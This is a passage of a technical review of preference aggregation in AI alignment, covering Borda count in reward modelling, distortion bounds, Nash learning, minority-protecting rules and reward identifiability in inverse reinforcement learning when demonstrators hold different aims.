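Answer 2 beats answer 1 with 50.2% of the votes, but answer 1 wins 57.5% against answer 3, while answer 2 wins 52.0%. If answers 1 and 2 appear equally often, the fitted reward ranks answer 2 first when answer 3 makes up 2% of the pool, and answer 1 first when it makes up 4%. Unlimited data does not help, because it only makes the estimate of each Borda count more precise. The ranking also depends on how consistent the raters are. If all three answers are equally common, answer 1 comes first, but doubling the noise in everyone's choices puts answer 2 first, even though every rater's rewards stay the same.

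Language models make this problem more likely because they often produce many versions of the same answer. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that adding near-duplicate answers to the pool can substantially change the standard reward fit. In the necklace example, a few extra paraphrases of Q could move S above L.

*Direct Alignment* examined how often sampling could matter with real opinions, using 1,519 multiple-choice questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. It grouped respondents by party leaning and estimated each group's rewards from the share who chose each option. In 306 questions, or 20%, some change in the sampling of alternatives would alter the Borda ranking, and in 136 it would alter the winner. In half of the affected questions, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough.

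In one survey question, 5,101 people rated how likely they were to seriously consider an electric vehicle for their next vehicle purchase. When every option was sampled equally often, Borda count ranked "not too likely" first, although it was only the second or third choice of each political group. Average reward ranked "not at all likely" first, which was the top choice of Republicans and the second choice of people with no party leaning. Shifting a fifth of the sampling probability changed the Borda winner.

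This evidence is only suggestive. The researchers looked for a question that would show the discrepancy, and they report that Borda count and average reward agreed on most questions, perhaps because the groups often answered alike. The 20% figure counts a ranking even if only very lopsided sampling would change it, and no change in sampling would alter the other 80%. People were also describing their own plans, not judging what an AI system should tell everyone. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* addresses the separate question of how much users lose on average because of sampling, and concludes that the loss is moderate unless the pool differs greatly from the answers the system would otherwise give.

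### Anonymous comparisons cannot reveal average reward

It might seem that a better algorithm could extract average reward from the same votes. A small example shows why none can. Suppose 80% of people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 by one unit of reward, and 20% prefer answer 2 by six units. The share of votes for answer 1 is

$$0.8\,\sigma(1) + 0.2\,\sigma(-6) \approx 0.585.$$

Answer 1 wins 58.5% of the votes. But the average difference in reward is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 6 = −0.4, so answer 2 is better on average.

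Now suppose instead that everyone prefers answer 1 by 0.345. Since σ(0.345) is also about 0.585, the votes look exactly the same, and this time answer 1 is better on average:

| Population | Votes for answer 1 | Better on average |
|---|---|---|
| 80% prefer answer 1 by 1, 20% prefer answer 2 by 6 | 58.5% | Answer 2, by 0.4 |
| Everyone prefers answer 1 by 0.345 | 58.5% | Answer 1, by 0.345 |

An algorithm that has only anonymous votes must give the same output for both populations, so it will be wrong about one of them. (Asking each person twice would separate the two, since about 32% of people would change their answer in the first population and 49% in the second.)

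Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical chatbot that helps US high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, which is financial aid for low-income students. A minority badly needs that information. A reward model trained on these users' votes would reward the chatbot for leaving out the grant, because the majority prefers those answers.

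Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee a ranking by average reward from the votes of people who always choose the option they value more. *Direct Alignment* proves the same for any model in which choice probabilities change continuously with reward. One of its proofs starts with any group of people, multiplies all their rewards by 100, and adds 99 times as many people who are indifferent between all the answers. Average reward stays the same, because the factors of 100 cancel. But 99% of the voters now choose at random, so every vote ends within half a percentage point of 50/50. Larger multiples bring the votes as close to even as we like, whatever the original averages were. An algorithm would have to find the ranking in votes that are almost entirely random, so it can't guarantee better odds than guessing.

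That proof relies on people with enormously strong preferences, so it would fail if preference strength were limited. The 80/20 example would still hold, since it needs no preference stronger than six units. Halpern and colleagues note that the problem disappears if the probability of choosing an answer rises linearly with its advantage in reward, because averaging probabilities would then be the same as averaging rewards. But a probability can't exceed 100%, so this only works when reward differences are limited.

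Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't help either. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that researchers need rankings of three or more answers to identify the hidden types in a mixed population.

### Is Borda count good enough?

Defenders of the standard method can reply that average reward is not the only reasonable target. Borda count is an established voting rule with some attractive properties. If every rater prefers x to y, then x has the higher Borda count. Borda count also limits each person's influence. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that, for people who choose without noise, an answer's Borda count is its average percentile in their personal rankings, so a person can do no more for an answer than rank it first, however strongly they feel. This works against the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the people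 with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Averaging rewards has a weakness too, because it gives more weight to decisive people, who may not care more about the outcome. The Bradley-Terry model measures the strength of a preference only by how consistently someone chooses. Someone who picks the long answer 99.9% of the time has a reward difference of 6.9, while someone who picks it 73% of the time has a difference of 1. *Direct Alignment* defends the average on the grounds that comparisons leave an unknown constant in each person's rewards, and that only weighted sums rank answers the same way whatever those constants are. For example, a rule that helps the worst-off person could change its choice if we added 10 to all of Ana's rewards. This is a good reason to prefer averages to some alternatives, but it does not make one person's units comparable with another's.

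Borda count is harder to defend when it conflicts with majority opinion and average utility together. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct such a case with three options:

| | Utility | Average | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option a | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for the rest | 6 | 0.57 |
| Option b | 3 for 90% of people, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| Option c | 2 for everyone | 2 | 0.33 |

Option a beats each of the others with 60% of the vote and has more than twice the average utility of option b. Option b has the highest Borda count because it beats c so heavily. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) objects that Borda count can pass over a majority's first choice, as happened with the necklace answers. Someone who values broad acceptability could still prefer b, since 40% of people get nothing from a. But b's Borda lead depends on c being in the pool, which is hard to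 justify on any view of fairness.

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) argues that the conflict with majority opinion is less serious in practice, because reward modelling respects majorities under mild assumptions. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes the key assumption as a single evaluator labelling each comparison. Many companies collect data this way, but the "majority" for each pair is then one person's choice. If that person holds a minority view, a reward model that matches their label contradicts what most people prefer.

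The defence also relies on properties that real reward models may lack. The Borda theorem assumes that each answer's score can be set independently, but an actual reward model computes scores from shared features, so changing one score changes others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that reward models that add up weighted features cannot reproduce Borda count in general. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can even rank x below y when every rater prefers x. This can happen because a single set of weights has to fit all the comparisons, and the weights that fit the rest better may reverse a unanimous preference.

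Some disagreements are also poor candidates for compromise. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public dataset in which some labels reward helpfulness and others reward avoiding harm, after using GPT-3.5 to relabel half the data so that the prompt would not give away the criterion. They then tested the models on 187 pairs of responses to prompts designed to trick a chatbot, each pair containing one safe response and one harmful one:

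| Labels used for training | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy at judging helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harm avoidance only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model kept most of the ability to judge helpfulness but preferred the harmful response in a quarter of the pairs. Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute this to Borda count, under which a harmful response can be helpful enough to rank ahead overall. Many other aggregation rules would also have produced a result between the two extremes, so the experiment is better evidence that pooling conflicting criteria causes problems than that the model used Borda count.

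Borda count therefore preserves part of the original guarantee. The fitted ranking has a definite meaning, and in the idealised setting it respects unanimous preferences. But it is no longer any particular person's ranking, it doesn't track average reward, and it changes with the pool of answers. Engineers and their language models generate that pool, usually without intending to influence the vote, whereas an election has a fixed list of candidates. Borda count can also give raters an incentive to misreport their preferences.

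Designers who collect comparisons don't have to use this rule. They can calculate several others from the pairwise vote shares, including Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. Halpern and colleagues point out that many developers already move towards Copeland's rule without saying so, when they replace the votes on each pair with a single majority label before fitting the reward. In the necklace example, when all three answers are equally common, fitting the raw votes puts the short answer first, while fitting the majority labels puts the long answer first.

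## How much is lost on average, and which repairs work?

A system trained on anonymous votes cannot always find the answer with the highest average utility, but it might still come close. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how close with a method's *distortion*, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the trained system delivers, in the worst case over all populations and with unlimited data. A distortion of 1 means no loss, while a distortion of 4 means that users in some population get only a quarter of the average utility they could have had.

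### More decisive choices make the guarantee worse

In this model, everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). β measures how sharply choices follow preferences. (In the previous section, β stood for the strength of training.) At β = 5, a person picks the answer they value more 99.3% of the time when the two utilities are 1 and 0, and 73.1% of the time when they are 0.6 and 0.4.

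Gölz and colleagues proved that if each person gives one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

which is close to β/2 unless β is small. At β = 5 it is 2.53.

The proof uses a population like this one, choosing among 100 possible answers. 19.9% of people value answer A at 1 and the other 99 at 0. Everyone else values A at 0 and each of the other answers at 0.1. At β = 5, the minority almost always votes for A, while the majority votes against it only 62% of the time. These effects cancel, so the vote between any two answers splits 50/50. A has an average utility of 0.199 and every other answer has 0.080, but the votes don't reveal which answer is A. A method can only guess, and it will nearly always choose an answer with about two-fifths of A's average utility.

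| β | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit proved for standard reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

More reliable voters make the guarantee worse. Average utility depends on how much people prefer one answer to another, but a very decisive person's vote shows which answer they prefer and almost nothing about how much.

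These ratios also depend on where zero is on the utility scale, which we can't learn from comparisons. Adding 1 to everyone's utilities in the example changes no votes but lowers the ratio from about 2.5 to 1.11. Distortion is therefore more useful for comparing methods than for predicting how dissatisfied users will be.

### A lottery that no rival beats on average

The method in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) achieves the lowest possible distortion. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts how often a random person would prefer the first. Training then searches for a lottery over answers that wins at least half the votes, on average, against any other lottery. If two players each choose a lottery and try to win the vote, both choosing this one is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by switching alone.

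A lottery helps when majority preferences form a cycle, as they do among Ana, Ben and Chloe. A system that always gives the same answer loses to some rival, but one that gives each answer a third of the time ties with every rival. If one answer beats all the others by majority vote, Nash learning always gives that answer.

The proof that Nash learning reaches the bound is short. The logistic curve is awkward because averaging probabilities is not the same as averaging utilities, so Gölz and colleagues put a straight-line limit on it:

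$$P(x \succ y) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; \beta\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\,u(x) - \ell\,u(y)\right), \qquad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12}{\beta}.$$

Because the right side is linear, the inequality still holds when we replace each person's utilities with the population's averages. Let x come from the Nash lottery and y from the lottery with the highest average utility. The Nash lottery wins at least half the votes against every rival, so the left side is at least zero. The highest average utility is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ) times the Nash lottery's, which is the bound above.

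Without constraints, standard reward modelling always gives the answer with the highest Borda count. The proof of its distortion bound must apply the linear bound twice, which squares the result. The true distortion may be lower, but for large β it is at least about β, twice the best possible. Direct preference optimisation has the same distortion.

Nash learning has a better worst case, but it can still do worse in some cases. In the necklace example with five raters, Borda count selects the short answer and Nash learning selects the long one, which is the Condorcet winner. Nash learning makes this choice even when the majority is nearly indifferent and the short answer has the higher average utility.

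### Why staying close to the starting model hurts reward modelling

Developers usually limit how far training moves a language model from its starting point. They measure the distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the old and new models give to each answer. Penalizing this distance has a useful side effect in Nash learning, where it gives the game a single solution, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes, but it can do a lot of damage in reward modelling.

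Suppose β is 5 and people rate three answers as follows:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% of people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.194 | 0.030 | 0.970 |
| Share of votes won against C | 3.2% | 3.6% | – |

B does slightly better than A against C, because the small minority votes for B almost every time. If C appears in the comparison pool 150 times as often as A or B, comparisons with C largely determine the fitted rewards, and B receives a higher reward than A. This does no harm while the system is free to choose C, which has the highest reward. But if the starting model splits its answers between A and B and almost never produces C, a limit on KL divergence can keep C rare while allowing any mixture of A and B. Training then moves the system towards B, and users get 0.03 when they could have had 0.194, which is 6.5 times as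 much.

The factor grows exponentially with β. In a similar example with β = 10 and a minority of 0.02%, the loss is a factor of 500. Nash learning avoids the mistake because it compares A with B directly, and A wins with 71% of the vote. Nash learning's bound is the same with or without the limit on distance.

Reward modelling has no limit on its distortion if the two answers in each pair are not drawn independently. Gölz and colleagues point out that this also matters for leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by users' votes. Chatbot Arena fits the same kind of reward and deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

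These examples require a comparison pool very different from the starting model's outputs. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the two match. The exponential result is a good reason to draw comparisons from the model developers are about to train, but it does not show that existing systems lose this much.

### Guarantees for overlapping groups

A guarantee about a population's average can hide large losses for some members. Many AI services have information about their users, such as their settings and custom instructions, and could answer different people differently. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) uses this information to extend the β/2 bound to every group on a list at once, still with one comparison per person.

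This is difficult because the groups overlap. One user might be young, a parent and a coffee expert, but can receive only one answer. If the groups did not overlap, developers could run Nash learning separately on each. Treating every combination of ten groups separately could create up to 1,024 learning problems, each with little data.

The algorithm instead keeps one lottery and one weight for each group. When a user arrives, it mixes the lotteries of the user's groups, draws an answer from the mixture and asks the user to compare it with a random alternative. The vote then updates those groups' lotteries and weights. The number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, although a group with 1% of users needs about ten times as many as one with 10%. If the members of a group share a favourite answer and the limit on KL divergence allows the system to give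 it every time, the group's distortion approaches 1 for any β.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the new method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with six overlapping groups. They simulated one comparison per person from the ratings, then measured each group's distortion, or how far it was from its own best outcome, on held-out people. The worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08 with the new method, 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning, and 1.12 with an untrained system that picked coffees at random. Nash learning raised the population's average utility but left the worst-off group worse off than the untrained system did.

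In a second test, a language model playing different personas rated six explanations of why the sky is blue, and the figures were 1.07 and 1.36. The evidence is limited mainly because both tests are small and the researchers chose the coffee groups by judgment after looking at part of the data. The method protects only groups that someone has listed in advance and whose members the system can recognise.

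### What more information can repair

Other repairs aim to recover average utility itself, and they differ mainly in the information they require.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, propose a repair that needs no extra information but assumes that people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. For every person who likes an answer more than average, there is another who likes it less by the same amount. Under this assumption, the majority's choice in each pair is the one with the higher average utility. Their method therefore fits a reward that agrees with as many votes as possible, and ignores how large each majority is. They tested it on simulated people modelled on real ones, without making the simulated preferences symmetric. Its disagreement with the population's true average was 8%, compared with 12% for standard reward modelling.

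The assumption fails in the most concerning cases, such as the earlier 80/20 example, in which a majority mildly prefers one option and a minority strongly opposes it. There the sign estimator follows the majority's preference and gets the average wrong, as standard reward modelling does.

*Two labels from the same person.* Standard training assumes that the vote share equals σ of the average difference in reward. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* adds the next term of the approximation, which depends on how much the difference varies between people:

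$$P(x \succ y) \approx \sigma(\bar d) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar d)\,\mathrm{Var}(d).$$

Here d is one person's reward for x minus their reward for y, and d̄ is its average. Pairs of labels from the same person reveal the variance, which anonymous votes do not, by the same logic as the repeat-question test. People don't have to answer the same question twice, because a model trained on their answers to different questions can estimate how often they would give the same answer again.

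In the earlier example of three camps, the medium summary is worth a third of a unit less than the long one on average but wins 50.3% of the votes. The standard formula would predict 41.7%. With the correct variance, the extra term raises the prediction to 48.9%. This explains most of the gap, but the correction is still too small to put the long summary ahead of the medium one. In a small simulation, exaggerating the correction worked better than applying it as derived.

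*Labels from every type of person.* If one representative of each type judges every pair, a method can find the average reward exactly, by a surprising route. Since σ(d)/σ(−d) = eᵈ, the odds that all types agree on x rather than all agreeing on y are

$$\frac{\prod_u \sigma(d_u)}{\prod_u \sigma(-d_u)} = e^{\sum_u d_u}.$$

The average difference in reward is the logarithm of these odds divided by the number of types. In the three-camp example, all three representatives choose long 6.9% of the time and medium 2.5% of the time. The odds are e to one, and their logarithm is 1. Dividing by three correctly gives long an average advantage of a third of a unit over medium.

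This method throws away the other 90.6% of the data. *Direct Alignment* proves that when there are more than three types, any *consistent* method that trains the language model directly on comparisons must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. A consistent method is one that reaches the right answer with unlimited data. Ten types who were nearly indifferent would agree on only about one pair in 500. The researchers also trained Llama-3-8B, a small language model, on data from three simulated types with different preferences about length. The consistent method agreed with the average reward on 71.7% of test pairs, compared with 67.4% for the standard one. But they resampled the simulated training labels until all three types agreed, so the experiment does not show how much data the method would discard with real raters.

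*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows that asking people to choose among three answers can reveal disagreement that two-way choices miss. Two equal camps with opposite tastes in length, like Ana's and Ben's, produce the same two-way vote totals as people who don't care about length. The totals can differ when each person chooses once among a short, a medium and a long answer. If nobody cares about length, each answer gets a third of the votes. If each camp prefers its favourite to medium by three units, and medium to the other extreme by three, medium gets only 4.7%.

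More generally, Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics showing that one choice per person among three or more options is enough to determine the whole distribution of preferences, even if nobody knows who made which choice. The theorem requires that rewards are weighted sums of known features, that the answers vary enough in those features, and that people's tastes are unrelated to the questions they see. Two-way comparisons could also work if each person made many of them, but the number needed would grow with the number of features, which is very large in a realistic reward model.

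Knowing that the data determine the answer is different from finding it. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated three personalities, two of them exact opposites, with one choice per person. Their algorithm alternates between guessing each person's type and training a separate model for each type. The table shows how often the best model for each personality predicted its choices:

| Training method | First opposite | Second opposite | Third personality |
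|---|---|---|---|
| True types known, more data | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |
| Types inferred from three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Types inferred from two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |

The third option helped the two opposites, but most of the gap to the first row remained.

If developers know who gave each label and have enough labels from each person or type, they can fit a separate reward model for each, average the models' scores and use the result to relabel the training data. *Direct Alignment* recommends this because it is consistent and wastes no data, though it requires training and storing many models. Developers can also skip the averaging and give each user answers based on their own reward model. This returns to the one-person case, where the original theorem holds, but it doesn't help with decisions that have to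 be the same for everyone, such as which requests a system should refuse.

### Average utility or protection for minorities?

Developers with separate reward models must choose how to combine them. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes earlier work that learned a reward for each party and then tried three rules: the sum of utilities, their product, and the utility of the worst-off party.

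Each person's rewards include an unknown constant, and the argument *Direct Alignment* makes about it counts against the last two rules. Suppose Ana values the long answer 2.2 units above the short one, and Ben does the reverse. If we set each person's less preferred answer to 0, a *maximin* rule, which maximises the lowest utility, is indifferent between the two answers. If we add 10 to both of Ana's rewards, Ben is worse off with either answer, so maximin chooses the short one, which he prefers. If we add 10 to Ben's instead, it chooses the long one. The two answers have the same average in all three cases. *Direct Alignment* proves, under weak conditions, that among all rules that combine people's rewards for an answer, only weighted sums always make the same choice when such constants are added.

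Supporters of maximin can reply that average utility was never their goal. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) aim to protect minorities from a system that serves the majority. They proved that training on a single reward leaves a group with a minimum shortfall that grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the data shrinks. In their experiments with simulated users, a single reward model predicted the preferences of two equally large groups with 67% and 70% accuracy. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

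The method infers the groups from the labels, fits a reward for each, and repeatedly trains the system on whichever group is currently worst off. Judged by GPT-4, its answers beat the untrained model's 57.5% of the time by the majority's standards and 60% by the minority's. Training on a single reward, with the majority outnumbering the minority ten to one, gave 55.1% and 45.1%. The minority therefore gained about 15 percentage points at no loss to the majority, which would be less likely if the groups wanted opposite things. In another experiment, one group wanted positive film reviews and the other wanted short ones, and a review can easily be both.

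Maximin can also avoid the problem of the unknown zero. Chidambaram and colleagues minimise the largest *regret*, the gap between what a group gets and what it would get from a system trained only for that group. Adding a constant to a group's rewards shifts both by the same amount, so the regret stays the same. This doesn't contradict the proof in *Direct Alignment*, which covers rules that use only the rewards for the answer in question. Regret also uses the rewards for the group's favourite answer.

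Maximin and minimising the largest regret both protect the worst-off, but they can lead to different choices. In the three-camp example, the medium summary is worth 1 to everyone, while the short and long ones are each worth 0 to someone. Maximin therefore selects medium, even though it has the lowest average. Medium leaves two camps three units short of their favourites, while tossing a coin between short and long leaves no camp more than two units short on average, so minimising the largest regret favours the coin toss.

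Both rules can also give a tiny group with strong preferences great influence over what everyone receives, because neither accounts for group size. Weighted sums are a compromise because they allow unequal weights. *Direct Alignment* accepts that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight, and describes the choice of rule as a social and political question as well as a technical one.

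### The verdict on reward modelling

When the data are anonymous pairwise comparisons from people who want different things, a reward model is no longer guaranteed to recover a person's true reward or to rank answers by average utility. No algorithm can restore either guarantee using those data alone.

The weaker guarantee, that users will be reasonably well served on average, degrades. Standard reward modelling limits the loss if training can change the system freely, but if the system must stay close to its starting model, that limit can grow exponentially or disappear. Nash learning limits the loss to about β/2 in both settings, and the groupwise method extends this limit to every listed group.

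Recovering average utility exactly requires either an assumption about how people differ or richer data, such as choices among three answers or enough labels from each identifiable person. Even then, the recovered target represents the group, and it depends on a rule somebody chose for combining people's preferences. Only a separate model for each person fully restores the original guarantee.

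## Can inverse reinforcement learning recover a reward from people with different aims?

Reward models learn from people's judgements, while inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from their actions, such as the routes drivers choose. A machine that has the reward, and not just a copy of the behaviour, can in principle act well in situations nobody has demonstrated. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application, a model of route preferences that researchers fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. The people who made those trips presumably didn't all want the same thing from a route.

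### One demonstrator already leaves gaps

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which has states (such as a junction), actions (such as turning left), and probabilities T(s′|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of a reward for each step it is delayed. A person's *policy* π(a|s) is the probability that they take action a in state s. Unlimited recordings would reveal the policy exactly, so the question is whether the policy determines the reward.

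If a person always acts optimally, we can infer very little about their reward from their policy. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, found that many rewards fit the same behaviour. In the extreme case, a constant reward fits any behaviour because it makes every action equally good.

Some randomness helps, because the frequency of a choice shows how strong the preference is. The standard model, called entropy-regularised behaviour, supposes that people maximise their reward plus a bonus, with weight λ, for keeping their choices varied. Economists reach the same formula by supposing that people always choose what is best for them, for reasons that an observer sees only in part. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly what such behaviour reveals. Pick any number v(s) for each state.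 Then

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,v(s')$$

is the only reward that produces the policy π and makes v(s) the total future value of being in state s. The policy therefore fixes the reward once we know the value of every state, but it tells us nothing about those values. In a grid of 100 squares with four moves, the reward function consists of 400 numbers. The policy supplies 300, since the four probabilities in each square must add up to 1, and the other 100 are free.

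The free part is called *potential shaping*. Suppose γ is 0.9. We add 9 to a driver's reward for turning right onto a bridge and subtract 10 on the next move, when they leave it. A penalty of 10 one step later is worth 9 now, so the two cancel and the driver behaves as before. But if a flood closes the bridge and the right turn leads to an ordinary road, the bonus still applies and the penalty doesn't, so a machine with this reward would keep turning right for no good reason.

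In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved a stronger result for rewards that can also depend on where an action leads. If the transition probabilities for an action change, a reward that fitted the old behaviour perfectly can have any expected value for that action. The ambiguity is harmless in the original environment, because all the fitted rewards lead to the same behaviour there. Unlimited data from a single person are therefore guaranteed to yield a reward equivalent to the true one in the environment where that person acted.

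Even this guarantee assumes that we know how people turn rewards into actions. Someone who takes the long way home may like the scenery, or may want to get home fast and plan badly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that every reward is compatible with every policy if the person's rationality is unknown. Watching the person in more environments need not help. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help either, because one of the simplest is that the person wants nothing and just behaves that way. Another, about as simple as the true one, is that they want the exact opposite of what they seem to want and reliably do the reverse of what would get it. Researchers therefore have to make assumptions about the person's rationality that they can't infer from behaviour.

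When demonstrations come from several people, a difference in their aims can be mistaken for a difference in skill. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) noted that much earlier work on multiple experts assumed they all had the same reward and differed only in reliability, which is again the single-principal assumption.

### Several experts who share a reward

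If the experts do share a reward, having several of them is a big advantage. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built on an earlier result of Cao and colleagues about two experts who want the same thing but face different transition probabilities, or have different discount factors. The formula above applies to each expert:

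$$r = \lambda \log \pi_1 + v_1 - \gamma_1 T_1 v_1, \qquad r = \lambda \log \pi_2 + v_2 - \gamma_2 T_2 v_2.$$

Since r is the same in both, we can set the right-hand sides equal, and r drops out:

$$(v_1 - \gamma_1 T_1 v_1) - (v_2 - \gamma_2 T_2 v_2) = \lambda \log \pi_2 - \lambda \log \pi_1.$$

Each combination of state and action gives one such equation, so the 100-square grid has 400 equations but only 200 unknowns, which are the values of each square to each expert. One unknown always remains, because adding a constant to every reward never changes behaviour. Rolland and colleagues proved that the experts' policies determine the reward up to that constant if and only if the matrix of coefficients has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. The grid therefore needs 199 independent equations.

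The condition is easy to check and often holds. It held in all 100 randomly generated cases that Rolland and colleagues tried, each with 18 states and five actions. They also recovered the reward in a 100-square grid where a random move replaced one expert's chosen move 40% of the time and the other's 20%. They recovered it again when the experts differed only in their discount factors.

The condition fails when part of the state, such as the weather, changes regardless of what anyone does. No number of experts is then enough to identify the reward, but they may still reveal enough to act on. In a grid with wind, four experts who faced different winds left the reward ambiguous, but every reward that fitted all four also led to optimal behaviour under other wind patterns. Prior knowledge about the reward can also help. In a model of a company's investment decisions, the rank was 552 when it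 needed to be 799, but knowing that the reward was a weighted sum of three given quantities was enough to identify it exactly.

### Where the proof needs the shared reward

This theorem is about several people, but it still relies on the single-principal assumption, at the point where r drops out. If Ana's reward is r₁ and Ben's is r₂, the difference r₁ − r₂ stays in the equation and adds an unknown for every state and action. The count for the 100-square grid shows the effect:

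| Demonstrators | Equations | Unknown rewards | Unknown state values | Unknowns left over, at best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 400 | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| Two with the same reward | 800 | 400 | 200 | 1 |
| Two with different rewards | 800 | 800 | 200 | 200 |
| Ten with different rewards | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Each extra expert adds 400 equations. An expert with the same reward adds 100 unknowns, but one with a different reward adds 500, so we learn no more about each person than if we had watched them alone.

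Engineers who wrongly assume a shared reward will often get a warning, because 400 equations in 200 unknowns usually have no solution if Ana and Ben want different things. Cao and colleagues allow for this in their theorem, which shows that a reward consistent with both experts either doesn't exist or is unique up to a constant. The warning is weaker when people have fewer options. With two actions per state, there are only 200 equations. Finding the values takes 199 of them, which leaves one as a check, so sampling error could easily hide a conflict.

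The theorem does help with individuals. If we watch only Ana, in two sufficiently different environments, both equations contain her reward, and r drops out as before. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one expert while the environment changes, which they consider natural in economics and finance. This takes more data, because we have to observe each person in enough different environments.

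People can also agree about aims but differ in patience. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) give the example of intensive-care doctors, some of whom take patients off ventilators sooner than others. The model treats the quicker doctors as having a lower discount factor. Rolland and colleagues' theorem covers this case if we know the doctors' discount factors, and Yao and colleagues studied what happens if we don't. With the wrong discount factors, either no reward explains all the experts, or exactly one does (up to a constant) and it may be false. In their experiments with more than two experts, only a small set of discount factors allowed any reward to fit, so the data could often determine both the discount factors and the reward. But the method attributes every difference between doctors to patience, so a doctor who acts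 early because they think ventilation does more harm would look impatient.

### Pooled demonstrations always fit

Now suppose that many people act in the same environment, and that engineers pool the recordings without names. In each state, the pooled policy π̄(a|s) is the average of the individual policies, weighted by how often each person visits that state. Setting every v(s) to zero in the formula from Cao and colleagues gives

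$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \bar\pi(a|s).$$

This reward reproduces the pooled policy perfectly, however much the people disagree, as long as each action sometimes occurs. Rawat and Rust call it a trivial estimator and point out that, despite the perfect fit, it generally isn't the true reward, even for one person. Pooled comparisons of three or more answers sometimes reveal a mixture because their log-odds don't add up, but action frequencies in a single environment provide no such check. If engineers restrict the reward to a few features, it may fit poorly, but a missing feature would have the same effect as a difference in aims.

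A simple example shows what a perfect fit can hide. Drivers come to a fork where two roads, each a mile long, lead to the same place. The left road is quiet and the right one is fast. 80% of drivers prefer the left road by 1 unit and 20% prefer the right by 1 unit. With λ = 1, a driver takes their preferred road 73.1% of the time, so the share who go left is

$$0.8 \times 73.1\% + 0.2 \times 26.9\% \approx 63.9\%.$$

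The fitted difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds, ln(63.9/36.1), or about 0.57. Now suppose the next fork has longer roads, and everyone's preference grows in proportion to the distance:

| Length of each road | Each driver's preference | Fitted reward predicts left | True share going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mile | 1 | 63.9% | 63.9% |
| 2 miles | 2 | 75.7% | 72.8% |
| 4 miles | 4 | 90.7% | 78.9% |
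| 10 miles | 10 | 99.7% | 80.0% |

The fitted reward describes a single type of driver who slightly prefers the quiet road. As the stakes rise, this driver becomes almost certain to take it. The real drivers also become more certain of their choices, but a fifth of them choose the fast road. A planner using the fitted reward would expect 9.3% of the traffic to take the four-mile fast road, when the actual share would be 21.1%.

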